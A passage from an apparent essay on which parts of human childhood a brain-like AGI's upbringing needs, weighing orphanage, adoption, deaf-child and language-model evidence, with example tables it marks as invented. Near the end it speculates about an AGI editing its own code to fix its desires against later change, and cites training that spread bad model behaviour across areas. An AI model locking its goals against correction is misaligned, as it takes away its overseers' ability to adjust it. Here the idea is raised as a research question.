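Hawk and colleagues conclude that responsive caregivers matter more for cognitive skills and consistent caregivers matter more for social and emotional skills. The evidence is better for the claim about consistent caregivers. Children in the two homes with training began with similar social scores, and those whose home also had the structural changes gained 2.01 more points a month than those whose home had training alone.

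The cognitive result is harder to interpret because children in the training-only home started about 8 points behind those in the home with both interventions, so they had more room to catch up. The two homes' rates of improvement did not differ significantly, so consistency may still have mattered for cognitive skills.

Groark and McCall report a smaller benefit from training alone, which raised children's development little above the level of the untreated home. Hawk and colleagues attribute the difference to the children's earlier lives. Children who had previously lived with a family benefited less from training than other children did, and they also declined less in the untreated home. The effect of a component can therefore depend on the learner's past, and averaging all the children together hid much of the effect of training.

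### The missing fourth orphanage

With two interventions, a full factorial design needs four conditions, and the St. Petersburg study had three. No home received structural changes without training, so nobody can calculate the interaction between the two. The social scores are compatible with very different possibilities:

| What structural changes do without training | Monthly change the fourth home would have shown | Interaction |
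|---|---|---|
| As much as they added to training | −0.19 | 0 |
| Nothing | −2.20 | 2.01 |
| As much as both interventions together | 3.14 | −3.33 |

In the second case, consistent caregivers help only if they know how to respond to a child. In the third, consistency is enough, perhaps because caregivers who see the same child every day learn to respond without training. A developer would need to know which case is true before leaving out either consistency or training.

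The "structural changes" also combined more consistent caregivers with smaller groups, children of mixed ages and abilities, new furniture and toys, and two hours a day of uninterrupted play. The caregivers in that home also scored higher for their behaviour towards children than those with training alone, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of consistency. The difference may come partly from how well caregivers applied their training. *Interventions to promote child development in institutionalized children*, a 2025 review, notes that unsupervised workshops don't always improve caregivers' skills, whereas training with observation and feedback can improve them a lot.

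Warner and colleagues, in *Caregiver-child interaction, caregiver transitions, and group size as mediators*, used data on 163 children aged 11 to 19 months to examine which of the combined changes might explain the effect on attachment. They compared the home that had both interventions with the untreated one. The quality of interaction and the number of changes of caregiver statistically accounted for the difference in attachment behaviour, and group size did not. This makes group size a good candidate for removal in a future experiment. But all three varied along with everything else that distinguished the two homes, so the analysis can't replace that experiment.

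The study's most serious weakness is that it had only one home per condition, and so only three independent environments. The researchers also did not assign children or homes at random. Two members of the research team worked at the home that received both interventions, and the director of the untreated home preferred the traditional methods. Enthusiastic management could explain some of the difference.

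The researchers reduced this problem by testing children in each home before changing anything. In the home with both interventions, children did better than their earlier scores predicted, and those who had spent longer in the new conditions tended to improve more. I think these results make it very likely that the programme helped, but they are weaker evidence of why it did.

The improvements in care and in children's development lasted at least six years after the project, without outside money. *Structural characteristics of the institutional environment for young children* later compared the restructured home with another home. By then, both had small groups of children, but the restructured home had 6 to 8 staff per ward and the other had 9 to 14. If researchers compared children's development in the two homes, they could largely rule out group size as an explanation for any difference.

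The benefits were less clear after children left. *The development of children placed into different types of Russian families* followed 135 of them for an average of almost three years and found fewer differences between the homes than expected. In *Development of children adopted to the United States*, children from the improved conditions had somewhat better attachment and fewer behaviour problems, but those who had spent longer in those conditions had poorer executive function, the set of skills that includes planning and self-control. A good family may make up for much of what an orphanage lacked. If so, better care in the orphanage would mostly have given children an earlier start.

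### The six-month step among Romanian adoptees

The English and Romanian Adoptees study, led by Michael Rutter and later Edmund Sonuga-Barke, followed 165 children whom British families adopted from Romania after the communist regime fell in December 1989. They were all under three and a half when they arrived, and most had lived in institutions. The researchers compared them with 52 children adopted within Britain.

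Children who had spent less than six months in an institution turned out much like the British adoptees. Those who had spent longer were more likely to have autistic-like traits, poor attention and excessive friendliness towards strangers, and many still had these problems as young adults. Their early IQ deficits had mostly disappeared by then. About a fifth of this group had no such problems at any assessment.

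Supporting Child Caregivers' *Quasi autism* describes an analysis in which problems increased sharply among children who left between 6 and 12 months, but no further with longer stays. The analysis also ruled out undernutrition, extreme prematurity and fetal alcohol syndrome as explanations.

Selection could produce a step like this even if orphanages did no harm. Suppose 30 of 100 orphans were born with a problem, and adopters first choose 40 children, only 5 of whom have it. The rate is then 12.5% among these early adoptees and 42% among the other 60. Someone who sees only these two rates might blame the longer stay for the difference.

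Rutter and his colleagues pointed out that most of the children had entered institutions in their first weeks, before many problems could show, and very few had left for families before the regime fell. Their age at adoption therefore depended largely on how old they were when adoption became possible. Adopters could still choose among the children, but disabilities are easier to notice in a two-year-old than in a newborn. If adopters avoided children with noticeable disabilities, the children adopted after long stays would have been unusually healthy, and the study would have underestimated the harm. Selection would exaggerate the harm only if something kept less healthy children waiting longer.

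Even if selection does not explain the step at six months, that age is not a general cutoff. Groark and colleagues report a step at about 18 months for children from Russian orphanages, where the deprivation was mainly social, and perhaps one at 24 months for a mixed group that included many children from China. The pattern suggests that harm accumulates faster in worse institutions, although the studies also measured different outcomes. In *A new look at the supposed risks of early institutional rearing*, Woodhouse, Miah and Rutter likewise find very different results in Romania, Greece and Hong Kong/China, and ask whether the harm depends on gross deprivation. In Bucharest, foster care helped even though every foster child was more than six months old at placement.

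### Deprivation and threat

In 2014, Katie McLaughlin and Margaret Sheridan proposed simplifying the problem by describing harmful childhood experiences along two dimensions, deprivation and threat. Deprivation is the absence of input that a developing brain normally receives, such as conversation and responsive care. Threat is the presence of harm or danger, such as violence. A child can experience a lot of one and little of the other, or a lot of both.

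Some researchers expect deprivation and threat to work through partly different mechanisms. Deprivation should mainly affect language, reasoning and executive function, because the brain gets too little to learn from. Threat should mainly affect how a child learns fear and reacts to danger. To test this, researchers measure both in the same children and estimate the effect of each while holding the other constant. This improves on counting bad experiences, which treats an insult and a missing parent as equal.

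Karen Smith and Seth Pollak objected in 2021 that the categories are less distinct than they look. A baby cannot feed or protect itself, so being left alone may be as frightening as being attacked. In St. Petersburg, an unanswered cry could count as missing input, danger or both. Smith and Pollak also argued that findings about the brain don't fit the categories neatly, and that two children can experience the same event very differently. They would rather study an experience's intensity, duration and predictability, how the child understood it, and whether anyone offered support.

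McLaughlin, Sheridan and others replied that two dimensions can have different effects even if they often occur together, and that this is a reason to measure both. They are right statistically, although the formula at the start of this section shows how many more children such a study may need. Smith and Pollak's point about unattended babies is harder to answer, because controlling for threat doesn't help if the measure of threat leaves out the fear of being alone.

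With artificial agents, researchers could separate deprivation from threat by removing a caregiver from a village that is otherwise completely safe. This would work only if the agents' reward function did not make them treat being alone as dangerous. If programmers copied that human drive, the absence of a caregiver would be a threat as well as a deprivation, and researchers would need to compare agents with and without the drive to tell the two effects apart.

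## Children who grow up without one supposed essential

Children in the worst Romanian orphanages lacked so many things at once that researchers still argue about which loss did the damage. Genie, an American girl whom the authorities found in 1970, when she was 13, is an even more extreme case. Her father had kept her tied up in a room for most of her life and punished her for making noise. She later learned many words but never normal grammar. Genie also lacked affection, play, exercise and proper food, and she may have had a brain disorder from birth, so her case doesn't prove that children must hear language early, although people often cite it as proof. It shows only that a child needs at least one of the things she lacked.

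A child who lacks one thing in an otherwise ordinary upbringing is much more informative than a child who lacks many, because researchers have far fewer other explanations to rule out. Families that differ in one respect usually differ in others too, so no case isolates a single factor perfectly, but a few come close.

### Deaf children with and without early conversation

At least 90% of deaf children have hearing parents who don't know a sign language, and few of these parents become fluent in one (Gagne and Coppola, 2017, *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*). Their children may have a loving family and plenty of toys and still miss years of conversation. Deaf children with deaf, signing parents can converse from infancy, so comparing the two groups separates the effect of missing conversation from the effect of deafness.

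Most of this research tests whether children understand that other people can be mistaken. In the best-known test, Sally puts an object somewhere and leaves, Anne moves it, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. Tager-Flusberg (2011) writes in *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind* that most hearing children answer such questions correctly by age four or five.

*Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* (Meristo and Surian, 2025) reviews the results for deaf children. In an early Australian study by Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal, only 35% of the 26 deaf children passed both versions of the test, although their average age was over ten. The two children with deaf parents did well, so Peterson and Siegal ran a larger comparison with three tests.

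| Group | Children | Average age | Tests passed, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaf, with hearing parents, learned to sign late | 34 | 9 years 4 months | 1.44 |
| Deaf, with a deaf signer at home | 11 | 10 years 3 months | 2.73 |
| Less severely deaf, used speech | 14 | 9 years 2 months | 2.21 |
| Hearing | 21 | 4 years 6 months | 2.52 |

Teachers rated the three deaf groups' language skills about equally, so the late signers' difficulty probably came from what they had missed earlier. But the hearing children were less than half as old as the others, so the table doesn't show that children with a deaf signer at home learned on time. *Language and theory of mind* (Schick, Villiers and Hoffmeister, 2007) tested 176 deaf children aged about four to eight. Those with hearing parents were significantly delayed, whether they used American Sign Language or spoken English, while those with deaf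 parents did as well as hearing children of the same age.

The late signers may have understood false beliefs but misunderstood the questions. In *Signposts to Development*, Woolfe, Want and Siegal reduced this problem by using pictures of people's thoughts. Late signers still did worse, even after the researchers controlled for grammar, spatial ability and executive function. Meristo and colleagues avoided questions by tracking where ten deaf toddlers with hearing parents looked. These toddlers did worse than hearing toddlers when a character had a false belief, but just as well when the belief was true.

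Deaf parents differ from hearing parents in more than language. They know how to get a deaf child's attention, and the diagnosis may distress them less. Their deaf children have usually inherited their deafness, while some deaf children of hearing parents became deaf through illnesses that can also harm the brain. A study in Estonia and Sweden avoided these confounds by comparing 24 deaf children who all had deaf parents and had signed from birth. Eleven attended schools that used both sign and speech, and 13 attended schools that taught mainly through speech and lip-reading. The first group scored 6.59 out of 8 on tests of understanding other minds, about the same as hearing children (6.56). The second group scored 4.46, no better than late signers. The groups were small and were not randomly assigned, but the result suggests that early conversation at home may not be enough if a child then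 goes without it at school.

Speech may substitute for sign if it comes early enough. Cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve, give some deaf children access to speech. In one study, 25 children who received implants at around age one averaged 3.80 out of 6, compared with 3.96 for hearing children. In another, only 8% of children who received implants between ages two and five passed every test, compared with 71% of hearing preschoolers. But Swedish children who received implants at an average age of 18 months got only 42% of answers right, compared with 96% for hearing children, so the effect of timing is still uncertain.

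Missing conversation may mostly delay children's understanding of what others believe. Researchers in Poland followed 270 deaf children and used a harder test, about what one character thinks another believes. At seven and a half, 38% of the deaf children and 57% of the hearing children passed. Two years later, 63% and 81% passed, so the deaf children were doing better than the hearing children had at seven and a half. However, all the deaf children had hearing aids or implants and used some speech, so few can have missed conversation entirely.

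### Adults who grew up without a shared language

Deaf people in Nicaragua had no common sign language until a special-education centre in Managua brought many of them together in the late 1970s. The first pupils began to create one, and younger children who arrived later made it much richer. The older signers therefore grew up with a more limited language than the younger ones, although both groups were deaf and nearly all had hearing parents.

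Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, asked both groups to complete picture stories about mistaken beliefs. As Tager-Flusberg explains, only people who used signs for verbs such as "think" and "know" passed, and all of them belonged to the younger group. The older signers were adults, so years of watching and dealing with other people had not been enough for them to pass. Two years later, many of them had picked up such signs, apparently from the younger signers, and passed. This works like a rescue experiment, and it suggests that adults can still learn this skill.

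Gary Morgan and Judy Kegl found a similar difference among 22 other Nicaraguan signers. Ten of the 11 who had learned to sign before age ten passed a false-belief test, compared with four of the 11 who had started after twelve. The late learners could still talk about several kinds of mental state when they retold a cartoon, but often left out deception and ignorance.

The signers had also gone to school, which might have taught them to reason about beliefs. To separate the effects of schooling and language, Gagne and Coppola tested four deaf adults who had neither. These "homesigners" used gestures they had invented to communicate with their hearing families. The researchers compared them with six signers from the first group of pupils, who averaged ten years of schooling, and eight hearing Spanish speakers with almost no schooling.

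Each participant chose between plates of one, two and four cookies, and discovered that the four cookies were fake. The participant then earned money for predicting which plate a newcomer would choose. None of the homesigners predicted that the newcomer would be fooled, while three of the six signers and four of the eight Spanish speakers did. In a similar test with a matchbox that contained a key, no homesigners, one signer and three Spanish speakers passed. The Spanish speakers did at least as well as the signers, so schooling is unlikely to explain the signers' success.

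These results are weak evidence about the homesigners, though. If half of all homesigners could pass the cookie test, all four people in a group would still fail one time in 16. Hearing adults surely know that people can be mistaken, so a test that half of them fail must also measure something else. Deaf people often find that hearing people know things they don't, so the homesigners may have expected the newcomer to know about the fake cookies. Five of the six signers had also taken part in an earlier study with the same method and had not improved in the ten years since, which is hard to reconcile with the rapid progress that Pyers and Senghas saw.

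The homesigners did as well as the other groups at working out what another person could see. They were also sociable and showed no sign of social impairment. So early conversation seems to matter for understanding what others believe, but these results give no evidence that people need it to want company or care about others. An AGI that grew up without early conversation might want to help people but misjudge what they know.

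### Babies whom adults rarely address

Western parents talk to babies in short, simple, repetitive sentences. *BabyLM Challenge* (2024) repeats a common claim that children need this child-directed speech to learn language. It cites evidence that babies prefer such speech, that it helps them pick out words, and that some kinds of talk from parents speed up vocabulary growth. All of this could be true even if children learned to talk perfectly well without child-directed speech.

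Casillas, Brown and Levinson (2020), in *Early Language Experience in a Tseltal Mayan Village*, made daylong recordings of ten children under three in southern Mexico. Tseltal mothers carry their babies on their backs while they work, and people seldom talk to children who do not yet start conversations themselves. The children heard an average of 3.6 minutes of speech addressed to them per hour, which *Early language experience in a Papuan community* puts at about a third of the North American estimate. Even so, they seemed to begin babbling, saying words and combining them at about the usual ages.

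The Tsimane of lowland Bolivia may talk to small children even less. In *Child-Directed Speech Is Infrequent in a Forager-Farmer Population*, Cristia, Dupoux and colleagues (2019) had observers note every half hour what everyone in a group of households was doing. People spent less than a minute per daylight hour talking to any one child under four, about a quarter of the time they spent talking to others who were present. The observers were recording all kinds of behaviour, so families had little reason to talk to their children more than usual. But the researchers counted speech to a group as addressed to nobody. Casillas and her colleagues cite an estimate from recordings of Tsimane children that is as high as 4.8 minutes an hour. The measured amount of speech can therefore depend heavily on what researchers count.

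The Tseltal children still heard 3.6 minutes of child-directed speech an hour, which over ten-hour days adds up to about 650 hours by a child's third birthday. The American babies who learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds needed only five hours with live speakers. As with pretend play, a small amount may be enough. The Tseltal results suggest that children don't need as much child-directed speech as Western children hear, but they can't show that children could do without it altogether.

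Overheard speech may also substitute for speech addressed to a child. Big Think reports that young Tseltal children overhear about 21 minutes of speech an hour, nearly six times as much as people address to them. However, in a study by Laura Shneidman and Susan Goldin-Meadow, the speech addressed to Yucatec Mayan two-year-olds predicted their vocabulary almost a year later, and overheard speech did not. Yucatec Mayan one-year-olds heard 55 utterances addressed to them in the time that children in Chicago heard 605. A child may start talking on time with so little directed speech and still know fewer words. The milestones that Casillas and her colleagues measured are too coarse to reveal this, and babbling varies little with a child's surroundings. Casillas herself says in the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Tseltal children learn language with minimal child-directed speech* that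 the results don't make child-directed speech unimportant. Lillard and colleagues apply three models to pretend play, and the evidence on child-directed speech best fits the one that treats an experience as one helpful route among several.

### Training language models on speech to children

Researchers can't ethically raise a child without child-directed speech, but they can easily leave it out of a language model's training. Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024), in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, trained two small models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, on five collections of about 29 million words each. One collection consisted of transcripts of real conversations with children, mostly aged two to five, and another consisted of synthetic conversations with children, written by GPT-4.

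In the grammar test, the models had to pick the correct sentence from a pair, so guessing would score 50%. The meaning test compared the models' judgments of word similarity with people's, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Training text | GPT-2, grammar | GPT-2, meaning | RoBERTa, grammar | RoBERTa, meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations with children | 78.3% | 0.24 | 58.4% | 0.14 |
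| Invented conversations with children | 78.5% | 0.42 | 78.5% | 0.27 |
| Wikipedia | 78.2% | 0.32 | 60.8% | 0.34 |
| Film and television subtitles | 81.0% | 0.38 | 62.6% | 0.20 |
| A mixture of sources | 82.9% | 0.42 | 59.4% | 0.30 |

Real speech to children gave the models no special advantage. Models trained on it were the worst at judging meaning, and GPT-2 learned grammar equally well from Wikipedia. With only three seeds for GPT-2 and two for RoBERTa, the small differences could be chance. The large advantage of the invented conversations is also hard to interpret, because GPT-4, which wrote them, had learned from far more text than any child hears, and the conversations could contain some of what it learned.

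The order of the conversations made little difference either. GPT-2 scored 75.6% on grammar when the conversations ran from the youngest children to the oldest, 77.6% in the reverse order and 76.9% in random order. DeepMind's agents, by contrast, learned hardly anything if they started in the hardest worlds, so learners can differ in whether they need difficulty to increase gradually. Scrambling the sentences within each real conversation slightly lowered the grammar scores, to 77.3% for GPT-2 and 56.0% for RoBERTa.

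An earlier study by Philip Huebner and colleagues had found the opposite, that speech to children taught models grammar better than Wikipedia did. *SLABERT Talk Pretty One Day* (2023) suggests that it may be unfair to compare conversation with children to scripted text for adults, and that researchers should compare it with conversation between adults instead. In 2025 Francesca Padovani and colleagues tested models trained on speech to children and models trained on Wikipedia in English, French and German. The Wikipedia models usually did better. Speech to children still gave no advantage in grammar when the researchers controlled for how often the test words appeared in the training text.

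A developer would therefore gain nothing by feeding these models transcripts of baby talk. But a transcript may leave out whatever makes baby talk useful. Parents speak to babies in a high, lively voice, often while the baby is looking at them or at the thing they are naming. This probably helps because a baby's attention wanders, whereas a language model processes every word it receives. The experiments are a good test of whether the words are special, but they provide very little evidence about the exchange between parent and child.

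An agent with social drives and limited attention would be more like a baby. Researchers could raise some of these agents with a caregiver that speaks when the agent is paying attention, and others with one that says the same words at random times. If both groups did equally well, there would be little reason to copy the timing of baby talk. Before testing a component copied from human childhood, researchers should check that the copy can do what the original is supposed to do.

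### Learning without lessons

The anthropologist David Lancy, whom Byrnes cites on how rare deliberate teaching is, describes children who learn to farm, cook and look after babies by watching, joining in and playing at adult work. If he is right, children in those societies don't need deliberate teaching to become competent adults.

Other researchers object that this depends on a narrow definition of teaching. Biologists often say that an animal is teaching when it changes its behaviour in front of an inexperienced companion, without immediate benefit to itself, and the companion learns faster as a result. By that standard, handing a toddler a small knife or slowing down a movement so that a child can follow it may be teaching. In 2016 Barry Hewlett and Casey Roulette reported several forms of teaching in videos of infants among the Aka, hunter-gatherers in central Africa. Lancy and his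 critics may therefore be describing much the same childhoods with different definitions of teaching.

As with speech, a small amount of teaching may be enough. A visiting anthropologist could easily miss a few corrections a week, and these could matter a great deal if they come when a child is about to make a serious mistake. Lancy's evidence also comes from skills that children can see adults practise every day, so it is weaker evidence about skills that are hard to pick up by watching, such as reading. A developer could reasonably start by leaving out formal lessons, but should keep correction until an experiment has tested it separately.

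### Why ordinary families seem to matter so little

Twin and adoption studies might seem to show that an AGI could do without a family altogether. Researchers who use them divide the differences between people into the effects of genes, of the environment that siblings share, and of everything else. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary, but both kinds normally share a home. On the usual assumptions, this gives:

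shared environment = 2 × (correlation between fraternal twins) − (correlation between identical twins)

If scores on a personality test correlate at 0.50 between identical twins and 0.26 between fraternal twins, shared environment accounts for 2 × 0.26 − 0.50 = 0.02, or 2%, of the variation. Studies of adult personality often give estimates close to zero. Adopted siblings, who share a home but not genes, also tend to have quite different personalities.

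But like a survey in which almost every child has a caregiver, these studies cannot show how much depends on something that nearly every family provides. Suppose that the lack of some component lowers a child's IQ by 30 points and that a fraction q of families lack it. The variation this causes is:

q × (1 − q) × 30²

If one family in 1,000 lacks the component, and lacking it lowers a child's IQ by 30 points, the loss adds about 0.9 to the variance of IQ. That variance is usually 15², or 225, so a loss that devastates a child accounts for only 0.4% of the variation. If half of all families lacked the component, the same loss would add 225 and account for half of the new total variance.

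Adoption studies may cover an even narrower range of homes, because agencies screen the parents. Mike Stoolmiller argued in 1999 that this narrow range had led researchers to underestimate the effect of families considerably. Matt McGue and colleagues later confirmed that adoptive families varied less in some respects, but found that this hardly affected how similar adopted siblings were in IQ, delinquency and drug use. However, they corrected only for the difference in range between adoptive and ordinary families, and few ordinary families lack the essentials.

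Larger changes of environment can have large effects. In 1999 Michel Duyme and colleagues described 65 French children with low IQs who had been neglected or abused and were adopted between the ages of four and six. By adolescence, those in the poorest adoptive families had gained about 8 IQ points, and those in the richest about 19. Children selected for low scores should improve somewhat by chance, but this doesn't easily explain why the gains were so much larger in richer families.

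In 1992 the psychologist Sandra Scarr used the findings about ordinary families to argue that children develop normally as long as they have an "average expectable environment", and that most differences between homes within that range have little lasting effect. Children also shape much of their own experience, since a sociable child seeks company and a curious one asks questions. Scarr did not extend her argument to violent, abusive or neglectful families.

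Diana Baumrind, known for her research on parenting styles, replied in 1993 that the average expectable environment was not good enough. She objected that Scarr had not specified what it contained. She also argued that differences within the normal range matter, citing evidence that children do better when their parents are both warm and demanding. She added that even a highly heritable trait might improve under better conditions than most families provide, and that parents who believed they had little influence might make less effort.

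Some of Baumrind's evidence has the weakness Scarr's theory predicts, because easy children may make their parents warmer, and parents pass on genes as well as habits. I think Scarr was probably closer to the truth about personality in ordinary homes. But Baumrind's complaint about the missing definition of an expectable environment matters more to a developer, who needs to know exactly what that environment contains. Scarr's theory would hold whether everything ordinary homes share is essential or very little of it is. Comparisons between cultures can shorten the list of possible essentials, since a baby in Chicago hears eleven times as much speech addressed to it as a baby in a Yucatec village.

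## Reaching a verdict on each component

A developer who wants to know what an upbringing must contain has to combine very different kinds of results, such as a simulation with a component removed, a test on a few monkeys, and a study of an orphanage where several things changed at once. It is better to grade each component by which other explanations the evidence has ruled out than by how many studies favour it, because ten orphanage studies may all share the same confound.

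| Grade | What researchers know | What would raise the grade |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human childhood contains the component, and nobody has tested it | Any comparison of learners with and without it |
| 1 | Learners without it do worse, but they lack other things too | Removing it alone |
| 2 | Removing it alone causes a loss | Replays, yoked partners and separate retuning |
| 3 | The loss remains with matched controls | Restoring the component |
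| 4 | The outcome returns when the component does | A search for substitutes, and tests on other kinds of learner |
| 5 | Researchers looked for a substitute and found none, and the result holds in several kinds of learner | Nothing, though a counterexample could still lower it |

Each grade applies to one outcome. A stable caregiver could have grade 4 for helping strangers and grade 0 for honesty.

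When the claim is that no learner can succeed without a component, the component loses its grade if one learner clearly succeeds without it. If researchers find a substitute, the claim changes from "learners need X" to "learners need X or Z". If a control turns out not to have worked, the component goes back to grade 2. A failed rescue lowers the grade only if earlier rescues fail too.

Grade 0 doesn't mean that a component is unimportant. Calling it dispensable is a separate verdict, which requires an equivalence test.

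### Does a learner need the same caregiver throughout?

This example uses invented numbers throughout. The researchers begin by writing down a claim:

> Agents with Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward grow up for twenty simulated years in a village with peers, speech and toys. They help strangers in at least 10 fewer trials out of 100 unless the same caregiver looks after them for four hours a day throughout.

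The researchers set the equivalence margin at 10 trials and train 70 seeds in each condition. Scores have a standard deviation of 20. They also record how often a caregiver responds correctly when the agent calls, for example by comforting it when it is frightened.

| Condition | Correct responses | Trials in which agents help | Difference from one caregiver (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One caregiver throughout | 85% | 80 | |
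| Recording of one caregiver | 8%, by chance | 46 | −34 (−39.6 to −28.4) |
| Ten caregivers in turn | 50% | 58 | −22 (−27.6 to −16.4) |
| Ten caregivers for ten years, then one | 50%, then 85% | 77 | −3 (−8.6 to 2.6) |

These results seem to support the claim. Agents help much less when their caregivers keep changing. The recording shows that seeing and hearing a familiar figure is not enough. When agents are given a single caregiver for the second ten years, helping returns to within the margin. The researchers might well conclude that agents need the same caregiver, and give the component grade 4.

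Then they add one condition, in which ten caregivers still take turns but share what they have learned about the agent. Each now responds correctly 85% of the time, as the single caregiver does. These agents help in 78 trials. The difference from the single-caregiver condition is −2, with an interval from −7.6 to 3.6, so the two conditions are equivalent within the margin.

This reverses the first reading. The changing caregivers did harm because they didn't know the agent well enough to respond correctly, and the change of faces made little difference. The rescue was misleading because it restored both a single caregiver and good responses. Restoring good responses from ten caregivers would have been a fairer test. The researchers also missed a clue in the recording condition, where agents saw the same caregiver every day but helped least.

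Having the same caregiver is therefore unnecessary in this village, and responsive care gets grade 4 instead. When responses got worse but the number of caregivers stayed the same, helping fell from 80 to 46 with one caregiver and from 78 to 58 with ten.

If ten caregivers share everything they know, an intelligent agent may treat them as one individual with ten bodies. To check this, researchers could have one caregiver break a promise and see whether the agent stops trusting the other nine. They could also give the caregivers different characters and let them share only notes on what the agent's calls mean.

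The other doubt is about a condition that nobody ran, in which a single caregiver forgets the agent every night and so responds correctly only half the time. If agents raised this way scored 58, keeping the same caregiver would add nothing. If they scored 75, it could partly make up for poor responses, and a developer with unskilled caregivers would have good reason to use only one.

Some real experiments resemble parts of this example. Rommeck, Capitanio and colleagues found in *Early social experience affects behavioral and physiological responsiveness to stressful conditions* (2011) that infant monkeys with constant company did well when their partners kept changing, but those partners were other infants rather than caregivers.

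A familiar caregiver may also not be enough. *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development* describes a study of bonnet macaques whose mothers had reliable, scarce, or unpredictable resources. Infants in the unpredictable condition were significantly more emotional and had altered stress physiology, even though they were with their own mothers.

Two studies of hunter-gatherers who share childcare can't show what happens to children without a stable caregiver, because the children in them had several. *Sensitive responsiveness and multiple caregiving networks among Mbendjele BaYaka hunter-gatherers* (2023) followed 18 children under five for 12 hours each in the Republic of Congo. Someone almost always comforted a crying child quickly. People other than the mother provided 40% to 50% of the children's care, but just a few of them did most of that share. *Reframing Mother–Child Closeness and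 Cooperative Caregiving* likewise found that Baka mothers in central Africa held their infants a great deal, although researchers had described the Baka as sharing childcare.

The orphanage evidence is closer to the invented result, since Warner and colleagues concluded that the quality of interaction mattered most and that lasting relationships may help mainly by supporting it. *Interventions to promote child development in institutionalized children* summarises a study in which sensitive care reduced the harm of changing caregivers. Some of that harm may remain, so children may still need some stability.

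### Whether the verdict would hold for a brain-like AGI

Monkeys and children share many evolved drives. If both need a component, the reason may be a drive that an AGI will lack, such as a fear of being left alone.

Small artificial agents have the opposite problem. Researchers can give them the same reward function as the AGI, but the agents may be unable to use the component being tested. An agent that can't tell individuals apart will do equally well with one caregiver or ten, so its results don't show whether a learner that can tell them apart needs more than one.

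Comparing several kinds of learner can help to distinguish these cases:

| Monkeys and children | Small agents | Larger agents | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Loss | Loss | The component serves something that all of them share |
| Loss | No loss | No loss | It acts on a drive that the agents lack |
| Loss | No loss | Loss | It needs an ability that small agents lack |
| No loss | Loss | No loss | It makes up for a weakness of small agents |

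Results can also change with scale simply because the models are poorly tuned. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained language models of different sizes and found that poor tuning was the main reason small experiments often fail to predict large ones. They could not reliably see how performance improved with size when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of learning settings at each size, but they could predict it accurately with 256.

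Small models were harder to tune because fewer settings worked well. In the smallest models, 7.9% of settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% in models over thirty times as large. If researchers try five random settings, as in the earlier retuning example, they have a 34% chance of finding a good one for the smallest models and an 81% chance for the larger ones. They would need to try 28 settings to have a 90% chance with the smallest models. A caregiver may therefore seem necessary for small agents only because researchers haven't found good settings.

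Lourie and colleagues studied changes to the model and expect changes to its data to require different methods. Changing an upbringing is more like changing the data. *DataDecide* (2025) found that ranking collections of training text with small models predicted fairly well which would be best for a larger model. But a collection that is worse for small models may overtake the others at larger sizes, and a ranking at one size can't show this. Researchers should therefore test a component at several model sizes and check whether its effect grows or shrinks.

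Sometimes an effect reverses when conditions change. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an AI agent that ran its own experiments on image recognition. Training on blended images made a small network 0.68 percentage points worse at sorting pictures into ten classes, but made a larger one 0.77 points better at sorting them into a hundred. The network and the task both changed, so either could be the cause. The paper recommends recording the conditions under which each finding was made and retesting the most important findings when those conditions change.

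The strongest case for transfer would combine all of these sources. Children who lack only this component, or nearly so, would have the same specific deficit as animals and agents that researchers had deprived of it. The deficit would persist or grow in larger agents when researchers tuned each size separately. Most importantly, it would disappear when researchers switched off the drive that supposedly makes the component matter, and the AGI would have that drive. Without evidence that the deficit depends on this drive, the children, animals and agents might share the deficit for unrelated reasons.

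### Whether the effects of childhood last

A correct verdict would be of little use if childhood made no lasting difference, and Byrnes suggests starting from the assumption that it doesn't. A brain-like AGI will keep learning after release, just as adults who move to a distant city often replace the habits their parents taught them with ones that suit them better. Given enough time, its behaviour would depend on its reward function and the real world, and hardly at all on the environment it grew up in.

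To test this, researchers could raise agents in two villages, move them all to the same town and let them keep learning. Suppose agents from the village with poor responses start 22 trials behind. If the gap halves every five years, it will be about 1.4 trials after twenty years, and Byrnes's starting assumption will look right. If the gap settles at 15 trials, childhood has a lasting effect. If it disappears, researchers should repeat the removals in the town, since the agents may need some components throughout their lives.

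Byrnes calls this assumption oversimplified and gives several reasons why childhood may matter. People who grow up in very different cultures have systematically different ideas of a good life. Perhaps they would all settle into whatever culture suited them if they had unlimited time, but they don't, and Byrnes expects an AGI to do irreversible things quickly. Suppose a badly raised agent has a 10% yearly risk of doing irreversible harm, and the risk halves every five years. The agent would eventually become harmless, but it would have about a 51% chance of doing the harm first. Researchers should therefore give agents apparently irreversible choices soon after they arrive in the town, as well as testing them decades later.

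An AGI may also be able to edit its own code, so it could make the desires it had at the end of childhood permanent. An agent that wants something for the distant future has a reason to do this, because a later self with different desires might abandon that goal. Researchers could test this by offering some agents a switch that stops their desires from changing, and checking whether differences between the villages last longer in agents that use it.

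An AGI may have a childhood unlike any human's. It might live a thousand times faster than the people around it, or merge its memories with those of its copies. Studies that find small effects from ordinary families can't show that such a childhood would also have small effects. The experiment can test this by including these upbringings and measuring whether their effects fade as quickly as those of ordinary ones.

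Language models provide some evidence that the effects of early training last, but it is weaker than it looks. The good examples that Tice and colleagues added to a model's early text still improved its choices after later training. But the main stage of later training used only about 4 billion tokens (pieces of text), compared with 550 billion before it, and its safety examples were mostly about misuse by people. Such a short period of training on other matters is a poor test of Byrnes's argument, which is about a long life in the real world.

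Early experience may also change what a learner takes from later experience. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the share of bad responses in a model's early training from 32.5% to 100%, then trained the model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. The rate of bad behaviour in other areas rose from about 7% to 15% on the hardest task, but stayed between 15% and 18% on the easiest. Researchers who raise agents in different villages should therefore also teach them all the same new lesson and measure how far each group generalises it.

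### What a wrong verdict costs

Dropping a necessary component is usually a worse mistake than keeping a useless one, and how much worse it is determines how much evidence a developer needs. Let p be the probability that the component is necessary, L the harm from dropping it if it is, and C the cost of keeping it. The developer should drop it only if:

p × L < C
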